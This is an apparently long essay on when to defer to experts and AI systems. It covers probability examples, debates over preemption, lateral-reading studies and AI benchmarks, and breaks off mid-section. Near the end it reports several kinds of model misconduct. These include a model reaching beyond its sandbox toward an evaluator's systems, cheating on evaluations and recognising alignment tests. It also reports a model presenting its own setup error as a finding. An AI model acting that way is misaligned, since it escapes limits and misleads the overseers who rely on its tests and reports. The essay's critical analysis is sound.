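An adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and a listener 70% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 63 and both wrong on 3. They will disagree on the other 34, and the adviser will be right on 27 of those.

| When they disagree, the listener | Right on the 66 agreements | Right on the 34 disagreements | Right overall |
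|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the adviser | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| Tosses a coin | 63 | 17 | 80 |
| Keeps their own answer | 63 | 7 | 70 |

Raz is right that any compromise gives the listener fewer correct answers, but the total evidence view doesn't lead to one here. When the adviser and listener disagree, the adviser has a 27/34 chance of being right, or about 79%, so a listener who weighs both opinions will choose the adviser's answer every time.

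On the total evidence view, the listener should be about 95% confident in the adviser's answer when the two agree (63/66) and 79% when they disagree. On the preemption view, the listener's own opinion doesn't count, so the figure is 90% in both cases. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) objects that preemption has odd results when a layperson and an authority already agree. This may be an example, since reaching the same answer independently doesn't raise the listener's confidence.

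Over many questions, the listener who weighs both opinions gets a slightly better Brier score (0.084 versus 0.090). The difference can also change a decision. A patient who would accept an operation only if at least 85% sure of needing it would go ahead at 90% but not at 79%.

These figures depend on the listener's mistakes being independent of the adviser's. Another listener might agree with the adviser 75% of the time, whether the adviser is right or wrong. That listener would also be right 70% of the time, but would be what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, whose agreement adds nothing. The correct confidence would then be 90% every time, as the preemption view requires. So the patient needs to know where their opinion comes from. It may be worth very little if it is an amateur reading of the scan the surgeon has already studied, but may be worth a lot if it comes from something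 she doesn't know.

### Suspending judgement

Keren accepts preemption but thinks that the track-record argument fails for beliefs, because someone deciding what to believe can suspend judgement. The investor has no equivalent option, since putting off the decision has the same result as not selling.

In the worked example, a listener who suspends judgement on all 34 disagreements ends up with 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, instead of 90 and 10. This avoids 7 false beliefs but gives up 27 true ones, so it makes sense only for someone who thinks a false belief is at least about four times as bad as a true one is good.

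Zagzebski replies that the authority has the same three options. If the authority also says when the evidence is inconclusive, the listener can follow that verdict too. She agrees that someone who cares more about avoiding error than finding the truth may reasonably suspend judgement more often. The surgeon could help by admitting that she isn't sure, but the patient would still have to choose a treatment.

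### What the adviser has already considered

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption with an argument that doesn't rely on track records. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that, according to Einstein, there isn't always a fact about whether two events happen at the same time. This conflicts with all her everyday experience. But Einstein had everyday experience too, and he took it into account when he reached his conclusion. If Sara now weighs her experience against his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice.

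Grundmann argues that a layperson who adds evidence the expert has already considered will end up with a different degree of belief from the expert's. He thinks this difference will most likely be a mistake, because the expert is better at judging what the evidence supports. He concludes that the layperson shouldn't use that evidence at all.

The argument applies only if the layperson has no reason to think that they hold relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgement rests on considerations from outside her field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. This form therefore avoids one of the most common objections to preemption, which is that it requires people to discard good private evidence.

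Suppose a surgeon says a painkiller is safe for her patient, and she is right about such questions 90% of the time. The patient has a test result, which the surgeon hasn't seen, indicating an allergy to the drug. The test is right 95% of the time. Starting from even odds, the test counts 19 to 1 for an allergy and the surgeon's opinion counts 9 to 1 against it. If the two are independent, the probability of an allergy is 19/28, or about 68%. The patient should refuse the drug for now, especially since an allergic reaction could be much worse than waiting for another painkiller.

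The patient should also tell the surgeon about the test. The surgeon may change the prescription, or explain that this test often gives false alarms for this drug. Once she has taken the result into account, the patient no longer has evidence that she lacks, and has much less reason to overrule her.

### Experts as advisers

Lackey rejects preemption altogether. She thinks people should treat experts as advisers, whose opinions add to their other evidence, and never as authorities, whose opinions replace it. Her model is the expert witness, whose testimony jurors have to weigh with everything else they have heard. She points out that jurors would have little left to do if they had to treat experts as authorities.

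One of her replies to the track-record argument is that people can always follow an expert without setting their own reasons aside. The expert's word could outweigh those reasons every time, as it does in the worked example. This is a good reply, because the argument is about which answer to choose, and both views lead to the same one.

Lackey also thinks some policies would do better than always following the expert, such as following the expert unless one is certain that the expert is wrong. Suppose the listener in the worked example feels certain about 20 of the 100 questions, and the adviser is still right on 90% of those. If the listener is right on 95% of the 20, overruling the adviser on them raises the total from 90 correct answers to 91. If feeling certain doesn't make the listener more accurate, and they are right on only 70% of the 20, the total falls to 86. The policy therefore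 improves the expected total only if there is more than an 80% chance that the listener's accuracy on those questions is 95% rather than 70%. Novices often can't tell how accurate they are when they feel certain, so Lackey's exception is risky for them.

Disagreement between experts is a harder problem for preemption. Lackey asks how the patient can weigh one doctor's verdict against another's if each verdict replaces all the patient's other reasons about the knee. Zagzebski accepts that degrees of authority matter when authorities compete. In practice, the patient has to compare the doctors' reliability before letting either verdict replace those other reasons.

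One objection to Lackey's own model is that a complete novice has nothing to weigh. Someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue can hardly treat a forensic scientist's report as mere advice. Lackey answers that the novice may still have plenty of evidence about the scientist's reliability, perhaps strong enough to make accepting the report almost inevitable. In that case, the novice would do nearly the same thing under either view.

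Lackey expects more from an expert than correct answers. She describes an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a brief message from a competent colleague. The diagnosis is right, but the oncologist hasn't seen the test results and can't answer questions about them. Lackey thinks an expert shouldn't assert a diagnosis on this basis.

She adds that novices can tell which expert explains the issues clearly and listens well, even when they can't tell which one is right. This is true, and a surgeon who listens is more likely to learn about an allergy. But a doctor who does both can still be wrong, so the patient still doesn't know whose advice to trust.

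### Followers of a corrupt authority

Preemption seems most dangerous for people who have chosen the wrong authority. Lackey gives the example of someone raised among white supremacists, who may reflect as carefully as they can and still judge that they will do better by believing what the group believes, because the group has shaped the beliefs they reflect with. She also imagines a churchgoer whose trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces all the churchgoer's other reasons, what they know about women no longer counts.

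Zagzebski replies that people can withdraw their trust. A patient whose doctor says to take 4,000 pills an hour for life will be more confident that the advice is bad than that the doctor is an authority. She also thinks members of a religious community may reject a particular teaching after careful reflection, and that the community is obliged to listen to outside critics and its own dissenters.

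Lackey objects that someone who checks an authority's advice against what they already know is still weighing evidence. Grundmann agrees that such checks can't be used to defend full deference. He compares the reasons that an authority's advice replaces to the look of an object under a red lamp. Once someone knows about the lamp, the object's red look is no evidence of its colour, however vivid it is.

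Grundmann replies that an authority replaces only the reasons that belong to its field. The person with the 4,000 pills can reason that they have never heard of such a prescription, so most doctors would presumably reject it. This is evidence about what doctors think rather than a medical judgement. Similarly, someone who hears a weather forecaster predict a rain of potatoes can use basic physics to reject the forecast.

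Dismissing every expert claim that sounds absurd means rejecting some that are true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't have it. The host then offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but in studies about 85% of people refused because the two unopened doors seemed equally likely to have the car.

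Grundmann admits that his reply doesn't help someone in an isolated community who has never heard of any other experts. He accepts that it would be rational for that person to believe the pastor, since rational beliefs can be false.

The total evidence view does better here, though not by as much as Lackey suggests. Someone whose beliefs all come from the group has little to weigh against it, but first-hand evidence can accumulate. Suppose a churchgoer starts out 99% sure that the pastor is right, then has seven independent experiences that each count against the claim with a likelihood ratio of 2. Weighing this evidence would lower the churchgoer's confidence to about 44%, while assuming that the pastor has already allowed for such experiences would leave it at 99%. Even a strict preemptionist, however, can notice that the pastor's checkable predictions keep failing, because those failures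 are evidence about the pastor rather than about women.

### Belief without understanding

A patient who simply adopts the surgeon's verdict may never learn why the knee needs an operation. Lackey thinks the damage is greatest if someone later stops trusting the authority, because by then they may have ignored opposing views for years and will have little evidence of their own.

Grundmann replies that people can believe first and understand later. A layperson adopts the expert's answer, then practises reasoning about the question without letting the result change their belief. Once their reasoning regularly leads to the expert's answers, they have become an expert and can rely on their own reasoning. Students do something similar when they work through a problem after looking up the solution. This answers the objection for people who have the time and interest to practise, but preemption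 itself gives them no particular reason to do so.

Zagzebski accepts that nobody can gain moral understanding just by taking an authority's word, though other people can help. Baril suggests that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs may be an important part of living well. If so, someone might reasonably defer less on those questions than on a knee problem, even if their beliefs were somewhat less accurate as a result.

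### Lange's conditions for AI systems

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that all three objections are stronger when the authority is an AI system. Users who know a system has a strong record may assume it has already considered whatever they know, and so discard useful evidence. AI systems can also shape what people see and read without their noticing, which makes a corrupt source harder to recognise. Finally, many AI systems return only an answer, while a human expert can usually explain a judgement in terms that colleagues recognise. If a doctor lets such an answer replace her own reasoning about a diagnosis, she has no reasons left to support it.

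Lange offers arguments rather than experiments, and his arguments apply better to some AI systems than to others. He writes that AI systems show no hesitation or accessible reasoning. This fairly describes a program that only labels scans, but language models often express doubt and give reasons, though the value of these as evidence is uncertain.

Lange proposes that people defer to a reliable AI system by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference if any of four conditions holds. The table applies these conditions to someone who asks a general-purpose language model about a knee.

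| Condition | What the user needs to know | Can the user apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system | Which questions the tests covered | Rarely, because a general-purpose model has no clear boundary |
| The system shows systematic bias or recurring errors | How it performs over many cases | Rarely, because one user sees few outcomes |
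| A comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees | A second answer, and how reliable its source is | Partly, because disagreement is easy to find but reliability isn't |
| The user has reasons the system probably hasn't considered | Which of their own facts matter | Often, and the user can add them to the question |

Asking for a second answer can help a user decide when to defer. If two advisers are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree on 82 of 100 yes-or-no questions and be right on 81 of those. A user who defers only when the advisers agree will be right on about 99% of the questions where the user defers. The benefit is smaller with two language models, because their mistakes overlap.

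The fourth condition is the most practical because, as Lange notes, users can give the system their own reasons and ask it to reconsider. The patient would mention the allergy, for example. But a patient who doesn't know that blood thinners matter before surgery may not think to mention taking one, whereas the surgeon would probably ask.

A radiologist using a scan-reading system is much better placed than the patient to judge whether to trust it, because she can look up what it was approved for and her hospital can compare its answers with later diagnoses. Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the requirements for deference, and that narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical testing come closest. He also hopes that looking for exceptions would maintain professionals' skills, but he gives no evidence that it would.

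Lange presents his account as a total evidence view, but in practice it is close to Grundmann's version of preemption. Grundmann also makes exceptions for questions outside the expert's field, for disagreement among experts and for evidence the expert hasn't considered. Both tell the user to follow a reliable source in ordinary cases, and most of the practical difficulty is in recognising the exceptions.

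### Believing an adviser and handing over a decision

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. Submitting to someone's will is different from believing what they say. A driver may stop at a red light on an empty road at night without believing there is any danger. A patient may believe everything a surgeon says about the likely results of a knee operation and still refuse it, because the surgeon's knowledge of knees doesn't determine how much pain the patient is willing to put up with.

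Keren also points out that a government can give people a reason to drive on the left simply by ordering them to, even if they had no reason to prefer that side before. But an adviser can't create evidence just by making a claim. If the surgeon has no good grounds for her diagnosis, her statement gives the patient only a misleading reason to believe it.

The arguments about accuracy therefore can't settle who should decide. Someone can accept an AI system's forecast completely and still make the decision themselves. Before handing the decision over, they would also need to know what the system would aim for, who would be responsible for a mistake, and whether they could take the decision back.

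Someone can accept an AI system's forecast completely and still make the decision themselves. Before handing the decision over, they would also need to know what the system would aim for, who would be responsible for a mistake, and whether they could take the decision back.

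## Intellectual virtues, and whether discernment can be taught

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, also separates judging advice from deciding what to do. *Synesis*, which translators render as "discernment" or "understanding", is the capacity to judge soundly what someone else says about practical matters. Practical wisdom, or prudence, deals with the same matters but "issues commands", because its purpose is to settle what someone ought to do, whereas discernment "only judges". A patient who correctly judges that the advice to exercise is sound, but never exercises, has shown discernment without practical wisdom.

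Aristotle says discernment can't be the same as opinion, because then everyone would have it. It also isn't a special discipline such as medicine or geometry. It applies only to things that people can question and deliberate about, so it covers whether to operate on a knee but not whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. In that respect it is narrower than the discernment that modern philosophers and psychologists study, but it is also broader, because Aristotle doesn't require that the judge be unable to check the reasoning.

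A little later, Aristotle advises people to heed the unproven opinions of experienced and older people as much as proofs, because experience has taught them to see correctly. Kahneman and Klein would add that this depends on the kind of experience. The physician who gave his patients typhoid had plenty of experience, but it had not taught him to see correctly.

### A vice on each side

Philosophers who follow Aristotle treat a virtue as a mean between too little of something and too much. The table applies this idea to four virtues that someone judging advice needs.

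| Virtue | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| Humility about one's own competence | The patient overrules the surgeon after an evening's reading | The patient doesn't mention an allergy, because the surgeon must know best |
| Autonomy | The patient agrees with whichever doctor spoke last | The patient trusts nobody and tries to interpret the scan alone |
| Patience to look further | The patient books the operation after one clear explanation | The patient collects opinions while the knee gets worse |
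| Willingness to drop a trusted source | The patient stays with a doctor whose checkable claims keep failing | The patient changes doctor after any unwelcome answer |

Autonomy is the most disputed of these because it sounds like a reason not to take advice at all, though its defenders don't mean that. Nathan King, for example, describes it as thinking for oneself while relying on others neither too much nor too little. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, replies that a virtue people exercise mostly by relying on others shouldn't be named after independence. He imagines a planet whose philosophers praise the virtue of "shouting down", which they define as shouting down the right people at the right time. They agree that people should usually listen with respect, so their advice is the same as ours, but the name would make everyone too tolerant of interruption. Levy thinks "autonomy"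 similarly lends respectability to slogans like "do your own research".

Levy prefers "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from the philosopher Heather Battaly. She recognises both virtues and argues that someone can fail at one without failing at the other. Her example is a person who firmly believes, on their own reasoning, that intelligent life exists elsewhere in the universe. This person is too independent, but they haven't wrongly ignored someone else's answer, because nobody has a reliable one. Levy replies that the person should have consulted the experts, because only they could have explained that the question is still open.

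Robert Roberts and Jay Wood argue that people who depend on others can still be autonomous if they understand a tradition well enough to improvise within it. Levy objects that hardly anyone understands more than a narrow field this well, and that people no longer need to depend on anyone in a field they do understand this well. Roberts and Wood also offer a weaker condition, that the person understands why the source deserves its authority. A patient can meet this condition with the kind of indirect evidence that Goldman describes.

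Levy and his opponents recommend nearly the same conduct for the patient, and Levy offers no experiment showing that the name given to this conduct changes how people behave. He concedes that people who see themselves as thinking with others might not share what only they know. He expects institutions such as peer review to draw out dissent, but a consulting room has no peer review, so a patient with an allergy has to mention it without being asked.

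### When two virtues pull apart

Suppose a specialist accuses a health columnist of misrepresenting a clinical trial. A humble reader who has followed the columnist for ten years will recognize that they can't judge the dispute, but they also need to take the accusation seriously and be willing to drop the columnist. Without that willingness, they will never leave, because they might have misunderstood any reason for leaving. But if they are willing to leave and lack humility, they will drop good columnists as readily as bad ones, since almost everyone who writes about medicine has critics.

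The reader can get further by separating the parts of the accusation. The charge that she relied on the wrong statistical test is esoteric, so humility is appropriate. But the charge that she quoted half a sentence and left out the half that contradicts her is exoteric, and the reader can check it in a few minutes. Declining to check because one is not an expert is misplaced humility, since the task needs no expertise, and a bad adviser has every reason to encourage it.

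If good columnists misquote like this in 1 column out of 100 and bad ones in 10 out of 100, a reader who was 95% sure that a columnist was good should lower that to about 66% after finding one such misquotation in a column picked at random. A second would lower it to about 16%. So the reader has reason to check more columns after the first, and to stop reading the columnist after the second. In practice the reader would be checking a column that a critic had picked out, and a misquotation there is weaker evidence because the critic may have searched through hundreds of columns to find it.

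### Virtue in the adviser

A novice might also look for intellectual virtues in the adviser. David Matheson, who suggested judging advisers by how well they fit the evidence together, also recommends noticing whether they take opposing views seriously and admit past mistakes. This seems sensible, because someone who does neither is unlikely to correct a false belief, and a novice can check for both without medical training.

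But pretenders can put on this display more freely than experts. Creationists challenge biologists to public debates, promoters of alternative medicine ask only for a fair hearing, and conspiracy theorists urge their audiences to think for themselves. A biologist who declines the debate looks dogmatic, although she may have good reasons. She already knows the arguments, and she would get no research done if she reopened every question her field had settled or repeated every experiment she relies on. A scientist who gave long-refuted ideas an equal hearing might also end up believing one of them.

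In *Intellectual Virtue Signalling* (2023), Levy explains why pretenders display some virtues more than others. He uses the term for advertising one's supposed intellectual virtues to gain status. His main example is the "instant expert", who had never mentioned Ukraine before Russia invaded it but within days was publishing long threads about Russian military doctrine. To attract followers, instant experts have to be quick, since others will soon have made the obvious points. Disagreeing with the mainstream also helps, because anyone can get the mainstream view elsewhere. Being quick and contrarian makes them look intelligent, independent and courageous.

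Levy's rule of thumb for spotting this is to be suspicious of people who comment at length on many unrelated topics as soon as they are in the news, without relevant expertise, especially if they usually take the contrarian side. An economist who discusses the cost of lockdowns and then the effect of sanctions is less suspect, because both are economic questions. A novice can often apply the rule by scrolling through someone's older posts.

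The rule is about motives, and a vain person can still be right. Levy grants that instant experts are often intelligent, may be real experts in another field, and sometimes contribute something new. But he points out that contrarian views contradict expert views, and so are less likely to be true across a range of subjects.

He also thinks that signallers rarely bother with humility, because it is hard to display and directs attention to the people they defer to. This helps to show which part of Matheson's advice is still useful. A pretender can easily offer to debate anyone, but one whose following depends on having been right all along risks losing it by admitting a specific mistake on a point that mattered. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of experts and 60% of pretenders would accept a public debate. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and counts slightly against the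 adviser. If 40% of experts and 5% of pretenders have published a correction to one of their main claims, a correction has a ratio of 8. The lack of one would mean little (0.63), since most experts in the example haven't published one either. Pretenders could learn to confess to trivial errors, so the novice should check that the mistake was important.

A novice can apply the same test to a whole field by asking whether it has ever withdrawn a treatment or reversed its guidelines when the evidence changed. This is better than asking about individual scientists, who may be stubborn about their own theories while their rivals look for the flaws.

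### Fact-checkers, historians and students

If discernment is a skill, people should get better at it by practising with quick, clear feedback, as Kahneman and Klein say of other skills. Ordinary life provides little such feedback. A patient who chooses exercise over knee surgery never learns how the knee would have fared after surgery. A teacher can provide more feedback by having students judge sources whose reliability is already known, but first needs to know how skilled people judge them.

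Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University judge live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants had up to five minutes for each of two articles on bullying. One came from the website of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other came from the website of the American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's site has an official-looking logo, and its article has an abstract and references.

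In another task, participants judged an article about the minimum wage in Denmark. The article was on a website described as a project of a nonprofit research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both.

| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
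| Average score for judging the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average score on the wage site before a hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy the more reliable of the two medical groups. Half of the historians couldn't choose, and 60% of the students chose the College.

The fact-checkers succeeded by reading less. One looked at the College's page for eight seconds, then searched for the organisation's name and read about it on Wikipedia and in the sources linked there. When he returned to the article more than a minute later, he understood why it advised schools not to single out any group for protection from bullying. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what others say about its source. Most of the historians and students read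 vertically, staying on the site and judging it by what was there. Seven of the ten historians took the article's references as a sign of quality. One student liked the bullet points and the lack of advertisements.

Patience in searching other sources is different from patience in reading one page. Nine students never left the College's article, and those who did took 100 seconds on average, compared with 32 for the fact-checkers.

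The experiment was small, and it compared professional fact-checkers with other people. The fact-checkers were also better at searching, so lateral reading may not explain all of their success. One historian tried lateral reading on the wage site, but she searched for little more than the site's name and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Wineburg and McGrew also chose sites that looked more respectable than they were, and a vertical reader would do better with sites that weren't misleading.

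Lateral reading needs some trust to start with. A reader who believes neither Wikipedia nor the *New York Times* will learn less from what they report. Levy makes the same complaint about the usual criteria for choosing experts. But the reader doesn't always have to trust the source. One historian worked out the College's politics from a headline on Breitbart, a right-wing news site. The headline quoted the College calling a ruling on same-sex marriage a tragedy for children, and the historian only had to believe that Breitbart had quoted a friendly organisation correctly.

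The knee patient could use the method to find out who owns a clinic or who paid for a website about knee surgery. It would help less in choosing between the two doctors, because a search would probably confirm that both are qualified.

### What teaching achieves

Students can learn to read laterally. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes a trial across an urban school district in which researchers randomly assigned classes to lessons in the fact-checkers' methods or to a comparison group. Students who had the lessons improved significantly at judging the credibility of online material. An earlier article, *Lateral reading* (2021), reports gains among college students who learned the method in an online nutrition course.

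Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging sources, most of them in schools or universities, with 17,120 participants in total. On average, the lessons raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations, which puts the average trained participant ahead of about 66% of untrained ones. The effect was 0.42 in schools and 0.49 in universities. Lessons in lateral reading had the largest average effect, at 0.55, compared with 0.35 to 0.42 for older methods such as teaching pupils to question a document the way a historian would. The evidence for that advantage is fairly weak and met only the lenient standard of significance the researchers chose.

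The averages also obscure how much less the lessons improved students' judgements than their search behaviour. Search behaviour improved by 0.51 standard deviations and knowledge about sources by 0.52, but judgements of credibility improved by only 0.29. The average trained participant therefore judged credibility better than about 61% of untrained ones. Fendt and colleagues note that some studies gave the lowest possible score to participants who reached the right conclusion without using the method they had been taught. Part of the measured gain in those studies therefore reflects compliance with the teaching rather than better judgement.

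Results varied widely between studies. Fendt and colleagues estimate that a new, similar study could find anything from a small negative effect (−0.33) to a very large positive one (1.17). A teacher who adopts one of these courses therefore can't assume it will have the average effect.

### Learning to believe true claims

A lesson that makes people reject false claims may have made them suspicious of everything, so a good trial also measures whether they accept true ones. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* reports an online experiment with 1,336 people that compared several kinds of lesson. Teaching people to look for warning signs in the item itself, such as unusual formatting, made them more sceptical of both true and false news. Lessons in consulting outside sources raised trust in true news and lowered belief in false news, and they improved discernment more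 than general warnings about misinformation did.

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a trial with 2,666 adults chosen to represent Germany's population. One group learned to read laterally about news outlets, and another learned to search for evidence about specific claims. Both became slightly better at telling good information from bad, although some improvements were too small to distinguish from chance. On average, lateral reading reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims increased trust in trustworthy ones. The two lessons may therefore work better together, but the trial tested them only separately.

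Telling people to search without teaching them how can backfire. In *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, encouraging people to search online made them more likely to believe both true news and false or misleading news, while showing them information about the source improved their judgement. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) cites five large studies by Aslett and colleagues that also challenge the assumption that searching protects people from misinformation. The historian's failed search for the wage site shows one way searching could mislead people. Someone who searches in the words of a false story is likely to find other pages that repeat it, and may count them as independent confirmation.

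This also helps explain why the fact-checkers did so well. They skipped results from the organisation itself and picked out reports by people with no reason to flatter it. A lesson that covers only the first step, leaving the page, omits choosing which sources to trust, which is the part that needs judgement.

### Whether the gains last

There is little evidence that short lessons have lasting effects. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* retested participants after two weeks and no longer found a detectable difference between the trained groups and the untrained one. All the groups had improved, including the trained ones, perhaps because taking the test was itself practice. Few of the studies that Fendt and colleagues combined included any delayed test.

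*Investigating the Long-Term Impact of Misinformation Interventions in Upper Secondary Education* reports a Swedish experiment in which 459 students took part in one of three kinds of teaching in their normal classrooms: a game in which players spread misinformation themselves, a fact-checking workshop, or lessons in how to evaluate information within a particular school subject. Bäckström (2025) states the practical lesson in the title *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions*. The researchers have since published lesson plans for all five subjects in the study, so that teachers can return to the skill throughout the year.

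Longer teaching seems to help with lateral reading in particular. Fendt and colleagues found that the effect of teaching it was about 0.1 standard deviations larger for each additional 100 minutes. Courses of different lengths also differ in other ways, so the extra time may not be the cause.

### General skill and knowledge of the field

Aristotle thought that discernment was not a particular discipline, which suggests that someone who learned it on one subject could use it on another. The historians are evidence against this. They routinely ask who wrote an old document and why, but only two of the ten behaved like fact-checkers when judging a website, where the same questions would have helped. The others lacked both the habit and practical knowledge of how websites and search engines work.

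Lateral reading might carry over to new subjects more easily because it requires the reader to know little about the claim. Fendt and colleagues point out that researchers have not tested this assumption. They also found the largest gains among university graduates (0.78), although this figure rests on only six results. Graduates may have known more to begin with, which would mean that the method does depend on background knowledge.

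Some of this knowledge is specific to a field but falls short of expertise in it. NARST's *Science Education for the Internet Age*, a summary for science teachers, describes lessons that taught students to look for conflicts of interest, relevant scientific expertise and agreement with the scientific consensus. The students became significantly better at telling credible scientific institutions from groups that deny established science. To judge whether expertise is relevant, a student has to know that a physicist's doctorate is not relevant expertise about vaccines. To check for consensus, they need to know where to find a record of what a field's members agree on, which might be a national academy's statement for climate science or a treatment guideline for knee surgery. Historians seldom issue joint statements, so a history student would have to look for something else.

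It seems most plausible that a general course can teach people to leave the page and ask who is behind it, but that they have to learn whose answer to trust field by field. A course for knee patients could teach them this in an hour by explaining who writes the guidelines and where to find trial results. To test whether it worked, researchers could show patients pairs of conflicting recommendations from qualified surgeons, using cases that later trials had settled, and count how often trained and untrained patients picked the better one.

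## What the usual signs are worth when the adviser is an AI system

The knee patient can also describe the problem to a language model and ask whether to have the operation. The reply comes within seconds, is easy to follow and gives reasons. Goldman listed his sources of evidence with human experts in mind, and a model differs from a surgeon in ways that affect nearly all of them. For example, it earns nothing from the operation, but it can argue fluently for either treatment.

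### What is hidden from the user

People often call language models opaque, but they can mean three separate problems.

A language model converts the patient's words into numbers, performs billions of arithmetic operations on them and produces its reply a word or part of a word at a time. Researchers can interpret parts of this process, but nobody can follow all of it the way a mathematician follows a proof. Nobody can follow the workings of a surgeon's brain that way either, so this alone is a poor reason to prefer the surgeon.

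The reasoning an AI system displays may not be what produced its answer. Many models write out a series of steps before they reply. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that these steps give the model more room to compute and make its answers more accurate, but that researchers dispute whether the steps describe how the model reached its answer. Users often don't see the full steps. Some products show only a summary by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing".

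Finally, the user couldn't assess even an honest account of the model's reasoning. If the model truthfully reported that it recommended surgery because of where the tear is, the patient still couldn't judge whether that was a good reason, just as they can't when the surgeon gives it.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. Lack and colleagues point out that a model can give a perfectly faithful explanation of a wrong answer. The patient would then know why the model recommended the operation, but not that the recommendation was wrong.

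### Benchmarks as a track record

AI companies and outside researchers score models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. A benchmark can contain thousands of questions, so it can provide a larger record than most doctors can offer. A patient will rarely find 33 scored decisions by one surgeon. But the benchmark may test a different task from the one the user has in mind.

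Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which hides differences between subjects. Lee shows some of these differences in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. A programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for the job.

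Epoch AI, a research group, has also tried giving models its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to grade an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index. Those two score about the same on the index, but Fable 5.2 did much better when people graded the work.

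That doesn't make Fable 5.2 the better model in general. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. A user who wants to know which model is best will get a different answer from each test.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do useful work. Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to mark, and many compare models with earlier models instead of with people. Companies also sometimes train a model for a particular benchmark. The models did worst on open-ended tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs it was studying couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures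 as a key finding about the models in the experiment. A novice could not have noticed the mistake from reading its report.

The benchmarks need checking too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the results of Epoch's latest reviews of other people's benchmarks. Epoch verified one, judged three flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on four because they didn't provide enough information.

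Lack and colleagues warn against inferring general competence from success at a narrow task. A program that detects pneumonia in chest scans may fail on rarer diseases, or on scans from a different group of patients. The inference is more reasonable for people, since a doctor who reads chest scans well has usually had broad medical training. With a model, the patient needs to know whether anyone has tested it on decisions about knees, which is also the first thing Lange tells users to ask. A good score on exam cases is weaker evidence, because the exam supplies every relevant fact and the patient may leave one out.

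### When a model can recognise a test

Some models get marks without doing the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to count attempts to cheat in its evaluations, and treats the count as a minimum because the monitor may miss some. In one test of hacking ability, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model set off a security alert when it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

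A more basic problem is that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in nearly every case, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). AISI calls this awareness an important limitation of its own work, since it may change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

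Suppose a sound model passes 98% of such tests. An unsound model recognises 90% of the tests and passes all of those, but passes only half of the rest, so it passes 95% in total. One pass then has a likelihood ratio of 98 to 95, or about 1.03, in favour of the model being sound. Ten passes raise the ratio to only about 1.4. If the unsound model never recognised a test, the ratio after ten passes would be about 840.

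If a model recognises a test, that doesn't prove it behaves worse outside one. A model that suspects a test nearly everywhere may behave well in ordinary use too, because it suspects one there as well. The concern applies most to questions of conduct, such as whether a model will break rules when nobody is checking. There is less reason to expect a model to give worse answers about cartilage because a real patient is asking, so the knee patient should worry more about whether the test resembled the question.

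### Stated confidence and guessing

A language model is trained in at least two stages. It first learns to predict text, and then, in what developers call post-training, it learns to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

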